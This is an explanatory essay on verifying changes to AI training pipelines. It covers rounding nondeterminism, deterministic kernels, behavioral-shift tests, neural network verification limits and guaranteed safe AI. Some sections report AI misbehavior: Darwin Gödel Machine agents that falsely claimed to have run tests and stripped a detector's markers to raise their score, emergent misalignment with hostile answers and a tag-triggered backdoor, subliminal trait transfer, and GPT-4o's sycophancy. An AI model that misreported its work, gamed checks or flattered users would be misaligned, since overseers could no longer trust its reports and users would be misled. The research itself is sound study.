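The most direct evidence about behavior comes from *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers twice repeated the initial training of a published language model with 1 billion parameters, using the same data, data order and starting weights. They then gave the models the same safety training and measured how often each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 harmful prompts. The table shows how closely these rates agreed between two models, corrected for the limited number of answers per prompt.

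| What the two models had in common | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same initial training run | 0.985 |
| Separate runs with the same seed | 0.844 |
| Separate runs with different seeds, on the same data | 0.814 |

Rerunning the same seed therefore produced a drop about 80 percent as large as using a new seed did. The two reruns used the same hardware and software, so only the GPUs' varying order of operations could make their results differ, yet their correlation was only 0.851. The experiment used a single seed and a small model, but it shows that rounding can affect which harmful requests a model refuses.

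Reordering the additions thus seems to act much like changing the seed, since it selects another of the many models the recipe could have produced. If both orders are equally accurate, there is no obvious reason for one to produce worse models more often. I think this argument is plausible, but it isn't a proof, and it fails if the new order is less accurate, as when a BF16 running total becomes too large for adding small terms to change it.

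### Fixing the order of the additions

One solution is to remove the rounding differences by fixing the order of addition. Many GPU kernels let threads add their results to a shared total as they finish, so the order depends on timing. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a Chinese language model, describes giving each of the GPU's processors its own total for attention gradients, then adding these totals in a fixed order. Waiting to add results in order can slow the computation. *DASH* (2026) reports that deterministic attention can reduce throughput by up to 37.9 percent, and describes a schedule that makes the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast.

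Batch size is a second source of variation. In September 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab published an explanation of why a language model can answer the same prompt differently even when it always picks the most probable token. The main cause is that batch size changes with the number of requests on a server. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that kernels split their sums differently for different batch sizes. The typical forward pass contains no additions whose order depends on timing, as Willison (2025) recounts.

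Thinking Machines wrote batch-invariant kernels, whose result for one text doesn't depend on the other texts in the batch. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), these kernels gave identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs, with a slowdown of about 61.5 percent. The developers of SGLang, a program that runs language models, reduced the slowdown to about 34 percent.

*Detent* (2026) reduced the slowdown from determinism much further. Xin, Feng and colleagues observed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but that the software chooses among them by batch size. Detent finds the few values through which the batch affects this choice and fixes them in advance. On two large models, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, while existing deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.

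The same researchers measured how batch size affects answers by giving one model 1,319 math problems under three different loads. With the standard software, the wording of the solution changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, although accuracy stayed close to 94 percent. A tiny rounding difference can have this effect because a model continues from its own text. As *LLM-42* (2026) points out, if rounding changes one token, everything after it may change.

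The number of GPUs can also change how a sum rounds. Suppose a kernel on one GPU adds four numbers in order, as ((a + b) + c) + d. Two GPUs that each add half of them compute (a + b) + (c + d), which may round differently. If the single GPU also adds in pairs, the results match bit for bit. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) applies this idea by using the same tree of additions however many GPUs share the work.

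Another option is to round only once, at the end, so the order of addition can't affect the result. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes a 2,098-bit running total that can hold sums of 64-bit numbers exactly.

Fixing the order of additions lets engineers approve some speedups without allowing any numerical difference. DeepSeek's engineers use two attention kernels, one that processes a whole text on a single processor and one that spreads it over several. They designed the second to add in the same order as the first, so the two return identical bits, and they describe the overhead as negligible. With a speedup like this, even one differing bit means there is a mistake. But many speedups work only because they add in a different order. A deterministic version of such a kernel returns the same bits on every run, but its results still differ from the old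 kernel's.

### When sampling and training disagree

In reinforcement learning, rounding can both select a different model and break an assumption of the training algorithm. One program generates text, and another recomputes the probability of that text and updates the weights. Many algorithms assume that both programs represent the same model, but if their kernels round differently, the second program trains on text from a slightly different model.

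Small differences can add up over a long text. If the training program gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 0.1 percent lower than the sampling program did, its probability for the whole text is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent, of the sampling program's. Usually some differences are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel. Still, when Xin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with standard software, the two programs' probabilities matched bit for bit on only 1.0 to 47.7 percent of the tokens.

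Another experiment used a recipe already known to collapse in BF16. With standard software, the average reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500, and the score on a mathematics competition fell from 29.2 to 8.5 percent. When both programs used the same kernels with the same fixed choices, every probability matched and the reward reached 0.843. The matched run took 1.18 times as long per token.

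This comparison uses single runs of a recipe chosen because it fails, so it doesn't show how often the mismatch ruins training. But it does show that rounding differences aren't always harmless. A new sampling kernel can compute the same function in exact arithmetic and still destabilize training, because the algorithm depends on how closely two programs agree.

Some researchers instead keep the kernels and narrow the gap by switching from BF16 to FP16, another 16-bit format. FP16 keeps three more binary digits, so its rounding errors are about eight times smaller, but it covers a narrower range of values.

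### Comparing a change with ordinary noise

The other general reply is to accept the differences and show that a change moves the results no more than ordinary noise does. Wang, Purandare and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *AutoParallel* for a system from Meta that plans how to split training across GPUs. The system considers only plans that perform the same computation as a single device, except for the order of additions. To test the resulting programs, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for 1,000 steps on 32 GPUs, with the same starting weights and data each time.

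Over the last 100 steps, the loss under AutoParallel's plan differed from the loss under the experts' recipe by 0.80 percent on average. Changing only the layout of the experts' recipe produced a difference of 0.82 percent. This is good evidence against a large error. The rules that restrict the plans address the mathematics, and the run tests the actual code, so together they make a convincing case for equivalence.

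On its own, the comparison would be much weaker. It involves one run of each kind, and the 0.82 percent measures the effect of another change, not of repeating an unchanged recipe. An average of absolute differences is also insensitive to a small, steady drop in quality. If the differences are normally distributed around zero with an average size of 0.80 percent, a change that raises the loss by 0.1 percent at every step would increase that average only to about 0.804 percent. Averaging the signed differences would be more sensitive, because much of the noise would cancel.

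Choosing a threshold is also difficult. The standard convergence check rejected 151 of 702 pairings of runs of one recipe on GLM-4.7-Flash, a model whose loss spikes during the first ten steps. Fan and colleagues found that by the third step, the losses of identical recipes differed by as much as 16.5 percent. Yet the same check accepted all 132 legitimate runs on six other models. An engineer therefore has to measure each recipe's noise before interpreting a difference.

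Researchers often don't measure how much scores vary between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of further training, scores varied between runs about twice as much as the usual error bar suggested, because that error bar reflects only the limited number of test questions.

Failing to find a difference is also weak evidence of equivalence if the noise is large. In the experiments by Summers and Dinneen, a recipe's accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.23 points. With that much variation, an engineer would need about 83 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 0.1-point drop at the usual 5 percent significance level. That is feasible for a small image classifier, but not for a language model that takes weeks to train on thousands of GPUs.

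### Equal loss, different behavior

Two models can match perfectly in loss and still behave differently, because the loss averages over all the text and a rare behavior barely affects it. Measures of the behavior itself can also be noisy. Chang and colleagues found that the overall rate at which one model failed to refuse harmful prompts typically lay 3.44 percentage points from the average for its training data. Using three initial training runs reduced this to 1.99 points. A comparison of single runs could easily miss a real shift of two points, or mistake noise for one.

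Statistical tests can at least control how often such a comparison raises a false alarm. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents one that needs only the models' answers. The test gives each prompt to the old and the new model and scores both answers between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network, trained on the earlier prompts, tries to distinguish the old model's scores from the new model's.

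The test then works like a series of bets. It starts with a wealth of 1, and after each prompt it multiplies the wealth by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

where b is the old model's score, b′ is the new model's, and ε is the amount of change the user will tolerate. If the true shift is no larger than ε, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The test reports a change when it reaches 20. The user can check after every prompt without raising the rate of false alarms above 5 percent. If each bet on a changed model earned 5 percent, the test would need 62 prompts, because 1.05⁶² is about 20.6.

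Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models and tested several versions of each. For one model, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80 percent of the time, using up to about 2,000 prompts. When they compared a model with itself, using different random samples of its answers, the test gave false alarms less than 5 percent of the time.

That control used one trained model, but two runs of an unchanged recipe produce two models. With ε set to 0, the test would eventually report a difference between those models too if their scores differed at all. To learn whether a kernel changed behavior more than a rerun does, a user would have to choose ε from the differences between reruns. The test also covers only the behavior that the user scores, so a model could pass a test for toxicity and still give worse medical advice than before.

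### Rounding more coarsely

Lower-precision training raises a different problem from reordering because coarser rounding can introduce a consistent error. For example, if you repeatedly add 1 to a BF16 running total, it stops growing at 256.

Stochastic rounding avoids this bias by choosing at random. In BF16, the numbers on either side of 256.5 are 256 and 258. Stochastic rounding returns 258 with probability 1/4 and 256 with probability 3/4, which gives the right value on average:

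258 × 1/4 + 256 × 3/4 = 256.5

DeepSeek uses this method to send gradients for the experts in its model between GPUs in BF16. Each GPU then uses FP32 to add the gradients it receives, so small ones aren't lost to rounding when added to the running total. This is much safer than the BF16 flag that ATTUNE forbids, which also lowers the precision of the sums.

Unbiased rounding still alters behavior. An unbiased gradient doesn't guarantee an unbiased update, because optimizers do more than add gradients. AdamW, for example, divides by the square root of v, a running average of the squared gradient. If rounding adds a random error r with an average of zero, the average of (g + r)² is g² plus the average of r². The errors therefore make v larger and the updates slightly smaller. DeepSeek trains its experts with another optimizer, Muon, which also rescales the gradient nonlinearly. The effect may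 be negligible, but showing that requires experiments, not an equivalence proof.

Some low-precision methods also make texts in a batch influence one another. To fit numbers into an 8-bit format, software may scale them by the largest value in the batch. One text with an unusually large value then changes how the software rounds all the others. Xin and colleagues note that a batch-invariant system needs a separate scale for each token or a scale fixed in advance.

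### Fifty small losses

A tolerance that seems strict for one change may be too loose for a long series. Suppose engineers or AI agents make 50 changes to a pipeline, each of which raises the loss by 0.1 percent. The total increase is

1.001⁵⁰ − 1 ≈ 0.051

or about 5 percent. Every change would pass a test with a tolerance of 0.2 percent, and each would be far smaller than the differences of 0.8 or 0.9 percent that AutoParallel and ATTUNE's developers observed between runs.

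If each change were equally likely to raise or lower the loss, most of the effects would cancel and the total would typically be about 0.7 percent. But doing less work is often faster, so a search that keeps the fastest version within the tolerance will tend to keep changes that raise the loss slightly.

It helps to compare each new version with the original pipeline instead of the previous version. An engineer may not be able to distinguish a 0.1 percent loss from noise, but a total loss of 5 percent after 50 such changes would be much easier to see. This limits the drift but doesn't show which changes caused it.

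Exact equivalences don't accumulate error. If the second version of a training step computes the same function as the first, and the third computes the same function as the second, then the third also matches the first. This holds for any number of changes, whether equivalence means bitwise equality or equality in exact arithmetic.

Rounding bounds can accumulate over successive rewrites. If engineers rewrite one kernel 50 times and prove only that each version is within e of the previous one, the last may be as much as 50e from the first. If they instead prove that every version is within e of the mathematical formula, as TensorLean does, the last is at most 2e from the first. But the errors of 50 different kernels, each within its own bound, can still add up within a single training step.

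## Why is there no such proof for behavior-altering changes?

Suppose a team wants to train its next model on more code. To strongly verify this change, the team would need an exact and complete statement of how the new model should behave. It would also need a proof that the model meets this standard on every input, and it would need that proof before the full training run. Today nobody can supply any of these for a large language model.

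### A standard for the new model

When an engineer replaces a kernel, the old kernel defines the correct output, so the engineer can check the new kernel against it. A team that adds program code to the training data wants the new model to behave differently from the old one, so a test for agreement would reject the change whenever it worked.

If the team required a new model to be "the same as before, except better at programming", even a repeat of the old recipe would fail, because two models trained from one recipe with different seeds disagree on many questions. "No worse than before" is a more sensible standard, but someone would have to define "worse" for every possible request, from medical questions to jokes. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), which presents a verifier for language models, acknowledges that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. Anyone who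 wants to check for it has to choose a substitute, such as a search for forbidden strings or a trained classifier, and a proof that a model's answers pass that check can't rule out harm that the check misses.

Running a finished model, by contrast, has an exact standard of correctness. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) points out that a language model computes the next token as a well-defined function of its weights and the preceding tokens. Donaldson and colleagues have begun to build software that runs language models, with a proof that it computes this function. The proof would hold even if the weights made the model give dangerous advice.

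Even short exact statements can be wrong. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake does little harm because nobody can prove a false statement. Specifying good behavior too weakly would be more dangerous, because a model could provably meet the specification and still behave badly.

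### What network verifiers can certify

Even if somebody wrote down an exact standard, checking a trained network against it for all inputs would be infeasible, except for very small networks.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the state of the art. Each task in the competition consists of a network, a range of inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. A typical task is to prove that the network's classification of an image stays the same however its pixels vary within a small range.

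The leading tools calculate bounds layer by layer and split the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. Take the tiny network

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

and suppose we want to prove that y is at most 1 whenever x is between −1 and 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so simple bounds only show that y is at most 2. If we split the range at zero, one term is 0 in each half and the other is at most 1, which completes the proof. But every unit of this kind may need its own split, and 30 units can produce more than a billion combinations.

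The competition's tasks show how the size of a network limits what researchers even try to prove about it.

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | Safety conditions hold in every state within set bounds, where a state is two to six numbers |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The classification of one image survives changes of up to 1/255 in every pixel |
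| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The classification of one image survives changes to chosen pixels, from a single one to all 150,528 |

Of these, only the control tasks cover a network's whole operating range, while the others cover inputs close to particular images. The vision transformers were shrunk to two or three layers to make verification feasible, and they classify only about 60 percent of images correctly.

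Another benchmark in the competition uses image classifiers that researchers trained so that verifiers could certify them. One classified 83.5 percent of its test images correctly, and a verifier could certify 66.0 percent against pixel changes of up to 2/255. A wider version classified 85.4 percent correctly, but the certified share fell to 60.3 percent. The verifier, which went on to win the competition, also failed to settle 14.3 percent of the wider network's cases within 1,000 seconds each, compared with 6.6 percent for the narrower one.

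The verifiers themselves have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the main track gave at least one wrong result or failed to supply a required counterexample.

Probably no verification method is fast for every network. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether some allowed input leads to a given kind of output, even for networks with one layer. Every known method for solving NP-hard problems takes exponentially long in the worst case. A particular network may still be easy to check, so this result doesn't rule out useful verifiers.

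### Every possible prompt

A language model's inputs are texts, and there are far too many to try. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier that only observes a model's outputs must, in the worst case, test every text up to the maximum length. OPEN-1B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are about 10⁵¹ possible texts of ten tokens. The number of texts that fill its 4,096-token window has 20,923 digits.

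A verifier that examines the weights might need far fewer tests, but this is not guaranteed. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether an algorithm can determine if a transformer that accepts or rejects texts accepts at least one. It proves that no algorithm can always do this for an idealized transformer that reads texts of any length. If the transformer uses numbers with a fixed number of bits, as real ones do, an algorithm exists, but it takes exponential time in the worst case.

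BEAVER avoids this problem by checking one prompt at a time. It explores the tree of possible replies, starting with the most probable. Suppose it has found one complete reply with probability 0.6 that passes a test and another with probability 0.3 that fails. The unexplored replies have a total probability of 0.1, so the chance that the model passes lies between 0.6 and 0.7. If the team requires at least 0.9, BEAVER can already classify the prompt as risky.

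Wadhwa and colleagues applied this method to models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, checking for leaked private data, insecure code and toxic language. It found up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling-based method with the same budget. They then verified random samples of adversarial prompts and concluded, with 95 percent confidence, that for every model and task, at least 42 percent of such prompts were risky.

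These are real guarantees about large language models, and they are especially useful for proving that a model is unsafe. But a model that is safe on one prompt may be unsafe on the next, and random sampling can miss a rare prompt that causes a disaster. BEAVER also can only be run on a trained model, so it can't help a team decide whether to train that model in the first place.

### From recipe to trained model

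For very simple models, there is a shortcut from the recipe to the result. Suppose a model has one weight w, which it predicts for everything, and the loss is half the average squared error. If the training data are the numbers 2 and 4, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1, starting from 0, gives

w = 3 (1 − 0.9ᵗ)

after t steps. We can see without running anything that w approaches 3, the average of the data. We can also see that adding the number 9 to the data would move this limit to 5.

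No such formula is known for networks with many layers, where the gradient for each weight depends on the other weights. To prove something about OPEN-1B from its recipe alone, we would have to follow 1.61 billion weights through 80,957 steps, most of which process about 4.7 million tokens. That amounts to running the training, and doing it with symbols in place of numbers would be much harder.

Rounding differences alone can cause two runs of the same recipe to produce different models. Such a proof would therefore also have to fix every rounding operation in advance or cover all the models that different roundings could produce.

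Nobody has proved that a shortcut for large networks is impossible. Teams can predict some results from smaller training runs, but those predictions are estimates and can be wrong.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some researchers argue that verifying an AI's behavior is impossible in principle, and cite Rice's theorem (1953). By this theorem, if a property of the function a program computes holds for some programs but not others, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether the property holds.

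For any program P, we can build a program Q that runs P and then prints something harmful. Q does harm exactly when P finishes. We could therefore use a perfect detector of harmful programs to determine whether any given program finishes, but Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to AI and concludes that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. It recommends building AI systems from operations already proved to be aligned, and requiring that the systems always halt.

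But the theorem doesn't apply directly to a trained network. A network with a fixed number of weights, fixed-width numbers and a maximum text length has a finite number of inputs, and it processes each in a limited number of operations. A computer could in principle check every input, but there are too many to check in practice. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) proves a version of Rice's theorem only for idealized recurrent networks, which process a text step by step.

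*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) defends a more careful version of the argument. It accepts that an algorithm could check any one fixed, finite system, though perhaps not in a feasible time. The impossibility results apply to any single method meant to work for all systems, and to systems that keep rewriting their own code. They don't rule out a proof that one particular rewrite is safe.

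Rice's theorem also applies to program equivalence: no algorithm can decide for every program whether it computes the same function as a reference program. Engineers can still prove that a particular kernel is equivalent to its reference, because this doesn't require a method that works for all programs. The theorem therefore can't explain why such proofs exist for behavior-preserving changes but not for behavior-altering ones.

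### Cheap proofs need exact statements

Until recently, the work of writing proofs was a major obstacle to any kind of verification. Donaldson cites seL4, the verified core of an operating system, which has 8,700 lines of C code and about 165,000 lines of proof. When its developers added one feature, redoing the proofs took about a person-year.

AI agents have greatly reduced this labor. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetries, took about 100 mathematicians and about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents to produce a version that Lean could check, which took 24 days and about 43.1 million lines of code. Anthropic reports that Claude produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own.

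The classification was suitable for this treatment because it can be stated exactly: every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The definitions this requires fill about 5,600 lines of Lean. Xena reports meeting nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups, most of which are not yet in Lean's main mathematics library. Still, somebody could check them, because group theorists know what those definitions should be, whereas nobody has an equivalent list of definitions for a good language model.

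Donaldson doubts that AI fundamentally changes the limits of automatic verification, because a clever language model can't reduce the number of states a system has. Agents might still find proofs that current verifiers miss. A kernel usually works for a reason its programmer understood, and a proof can state that reason. But training finds a network's weights without anyone designing them, so there may be no short explanation of why they produce good behavior on every input.

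### Properties that hold for any weights

Engineers can prove some properties of a model before training it. One is that a language model can't look ahead at the tokens it is supposed to predict. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TORCHLEAN*, define attention as

softmax( QKᵀ/√d + M ) V

Here QKᵀ/√d contains a score for each pair of positions, V contains the information that attention passes on, and M is the mask. For a model that processes text from left to right, M is −∞ wherever a position would attend to a later one, and 0 elsewhere. Softmax turns a score of −∞ into a weight of e^(−∞) = 0, so later tokens contribute nothing.

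If every other operation treats each position separately, the same argument works for each layer in turn. The prediction at any position then depends only on that position and earlier ones, whatever the text and the weights. The condition fails in a mixture-of-experts model where each expert keeps only its highest-scoring tokens, because a later token could displace an earlier one and change the earlier token's output.

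Bounds on a model's output can be just as simple. If the last operation of a network that recommends a drug dose is 10/(1 + e^(−z)), then the dose is between 0 and 10 for every value of z.

These proofs cover all inputs and are available before training because they hold for any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network. They can rule out certain kinds of failure, but they can't show whether a new dataset will make the model better or worse.

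George and colleagues can also calculate tighter bounds for a particular trained network. They warn that a proof may apply to a slightly different network from the one that runs, for example if it assumes the wrong mask.

### Limiting the influence of a few examples

Differential privacy provides a guarantee about training itself. Its original purpose is to prevent a result from revealing whether any one person's data contributed to it. A training method is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and for any set S of possible models,

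P( training on D gives a model in S ) ≤ e^ε × P( training on D′ gives a model in S )

Engineers usually achieve this by limiting the size of each example's gradient and adding random noise to the sum of these gradients at every step. In practice, the guarantee also includes a small probability that the bound fails.

The set S can contain all models with some dangerous behavior, even a behavior nobody has thought to test for. If ε is 0, training on either dataset produces any given model with the same probability, which is equality in distribution. Differential privacy is a weaker form of this equality, and the guarantee is available before training.

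The bound grows exponentially with the number of changed examples, which limits its usefulness. For k changed examples, it is the original probability multiplied by e^(kε). With ε = 1, this factor is about 2.7 for one example and about 22,000 for ten. If the old data produce a dangerous model with probability one in a million, the bound after changing ten examples is about 2.2 percent. If the original probability is one in 10,000, the bound is more than 1, so it rules out nothing.

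A new data mixture changes far more than ten examples. A smaller ε would tighten the bound but also limit what the model can learn from the new data. If engineers replace 10,000 documents to teach a model something, a guarantee that those documents barely affect the model also means that it will barely learn from them. Differential privacy is more useful against a few bad examples that someone may have slipped into the data. Adopting it is also a behavior-altering change, because the limits and the noise change every update.

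### From the Gödel machine to the Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was beneficial. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and a utility function, which assigns a value to outcomes. One part of the program works on its tasks while another searches for proofs. The machine carries out a rewrite once it has proved that making the rewrite immediately has a higher expected utility than continuing to search. The rewrite can replace any part of the program, including the proof search.

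Schmidhuber recognized that such a machine would have to ignore some good rewrites because, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, it could never prove them beneficial. For a training pipeline, the bigger problem is that the axioms would need a utility function that states exactly what a good model is and a description of the environment accurate enough to predict what a new recipe produces, and a team training a new model has neither. A Gödel machine could justify a faster kernel much more easily, because it would only have to prove that the output is the same and that the time saved is worth something.

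The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the idea of self-rewriting but replaces proof with tests, because its developers consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial. The system is a coding agent that edits its own tools and instructions, while the underlying language model stays fixed. It tests each new version on programming tasks, saves the working ones in an archive, and picks versions from the archive to edit further. Its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 percent.

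The researchers also saw how an incomplete test can fail. Some versions of the agent falsely claimed to have run tests. When the researchers scored the agent on reducing these false claims, one version removed the markers that their detector relied on, which improved its score without solving the problem. A correct proof would have ruled this out only if someone had first defined exactly what counts as an honest report.

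### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think that mathematical guarantees are possible for powerful AI if we stop trying to verify the network itself. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

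A gatekeeper can use these parts to check each action before it happens. Suppose a power line can carry 100 megawatts and, according to the world model, demand may exceed the forecast by at most 10 megawatts. If an AI proposes a plan with a forecast load of 95, the load could reach 105, so the gatekeeper rejects the plan and a conventional controller takes over. A plan with a forecast load of 85 passes.

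The gatekeeper only has to check one plan at a time, however the AI came up with it. The operators could therefore replace the AI with a newly trained one and keep the guarantee, just as the proof about the causal mask holds for any weights. They also don't need a full definition of good behavior, only the limits that matter for this task. Supporters argue that tests can't provide the same assurance for dangerous systems, especially if an AI might behave differently when it recognizes a test.

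The main criticism is that a proof about a world model applies to the real world only if the model is accurate. If demand exceeds the forecast by 20 one day, the plan with a forecast load of 85 overloads the line even though its proof was valid. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that the world is too complex for proofs about the most serious AI threats. Such proofs would require accurate models of things like human biology, along with detailed measurements of the current situation. The criticism is strongest for general assistants because their actions are mostly words, and no known world model can predict whether a paragraph will mislead its reader. The proposal is much more convincing for a power line with known limits.

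The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this idea since 2024, with Dalrymple as the first director of its Safeguarded AI program. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the agency was about to choose a team to develop specialized AI for this work, but called off the selection because Dalrymple expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. It decided to build more general verification tools instead, with a formally verified firewall as a possible first demonstration.

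By May 2026, Ammann had reported in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The program now begins with cybersecurity, though it still includes applications such as balancing a power grid. ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and the political outlook, so they aren't evidence that the original idea failed. But Ammann also expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit themselves.

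## How far do the side effects of a behavior-altering change spread?

A team that changes what a model learns usually has one effect in mind, such as better code or fewer harmful answers. The change may also alter unrelated answers, or it may have little effect beyond the training examples. Both can happen because the same weights contribute to many kinds of answers, and nobody chose how much they contribute to each.

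Suppose a model's answer about code is s + a and its answer about animals is s + b, where s, a and b are weights that start at 0. Training the code answer to reach 1 by gradient descent raises s and a equally, to 0.5 each. The answer about animals also rises to 0.5, although no training example mentioned animals. If the code answer is s + 3a instead, a moves three times as fast as s, and training ends with s at 0.1 and a at 0.3. The answer about animals then rises by only 0.1.

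Large networks have no such simple formulas, so researchers have to train models and look.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned finished models, which means they trained them a little further on a small dataset. In each of its 6,000 examples, a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning the flaw. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but they also began to give hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, for example that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

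The fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave such answers about 20 percent of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, while the original almost never did. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 percent. The second figure better indicates how far the effect spread, since the researchers chose the eight questions partly because they brought it out. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, the effects were strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model.

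Two controls narrow down the cause. Training on secure code had no such effect, so fine-tuning on code isn't enough to produce it. Training on the same insecure code also had no such effect when the user had asked for it for educational purposes. What spread apparently had to do with being the kind of assistant that would slip bad code to a user who trusted it, rather than with the habit of writing bad code.

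Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, narrow fine-tuning erodes the safety training that a model received earlier. This would explain why the misbehavior is so general, but the amount of fine-tuning can't be the only cause, because the controls involved a similar amount and did no such damage. OpenAI researchers proposed another explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found a pattern of internal activity, associated with morally dubious characters, that grew stronger in the misaligned models. When they strengthened or weakened this pattern, misbehavior became more or less common. The two accounts are compatible if safety training works partly by suppressing such characters.

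Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular tag. It gave misaligned answers when the tag was present but hardly any otherwise. A team that tested this model without the tag would have concluded that the training had no side effects.

### A trait passed on through numbers

A reviewer could recognize the data that cause emergent misalignment as bad, but the data in subliminal learning look harmless. Cloud and colleagues, who described subliminal learning in 2025, told a "teacher" model that it loved owls, had it continue lists of random numbers, and removed every reply that contained anything but numbers. They then trained a "student" model on about 10,000 of these replies, and its preference for owls rose from 12 percent to about 60 percent.

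This generally worked only if teacher and student shared a starting model. The toy model above shows why. Suppose the numbers it writes depend on s + a, and its fondness for owls depends on s + b. Training the teacher to like owls raises s and b to 0.5 each, which also shifts its numbers to 0.5. A student that also starts with s, a and b at zero and learns to match those numbers ends with s and a at 0.25, so its fondness for owls is 0.25, a quarter of the teacher's. A model with a different starting point may have different connections. If its fondness for owls depended on b − s, training on the same numbers would push that fondness to −0.25.

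Cloud and colleagues proved a general version for small changes. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small vector δ, and let J be the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on the outputs that the student copies. The teacher's outputs then differ by Jδ, and one small step of matching them moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJδ. The dot product of this direction with δ is

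δ · JᵀJδ = ‖Jδ‖²

which is never negative. Whatever the subject of the copied outputs, the student doesn't move away from the teacher. But the proof covers a single small step, and moving slightly closer in weights doesn't guarantee that any particular trait carries over.

Later experiments showed that the effect is more fragile than that proof might suggest. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using LoRA. This form of fine-tuning freezes each weight matrix and trains a correction BA, where B and A are thin matrices. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, a rank-32 correction has 64,000 trainable weights instead of a million.

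The original model named wolves as its preference 8.9 percent of the time. That rate rose to 50.4 percent at rank 32, but was only 1.0 percent at rank 2 and 10.3 percent at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights, and they found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1.

The effect depended just as much on the prompt. In one run, the researchers trained a student with a prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT. After training, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of answers with that prompt but in 0.9 percent with Qwen's default prompt, which was less often than before training.

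Nief and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in models they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models. They also produced it in a small image classifier in which they trained every weight. A safer conclusion is that the LoRA rank, the prompt or the random seed can determine whether a trait is transmitted, so a negative result under one setup is weak evidence about another.

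### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a side effect that reached the public. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

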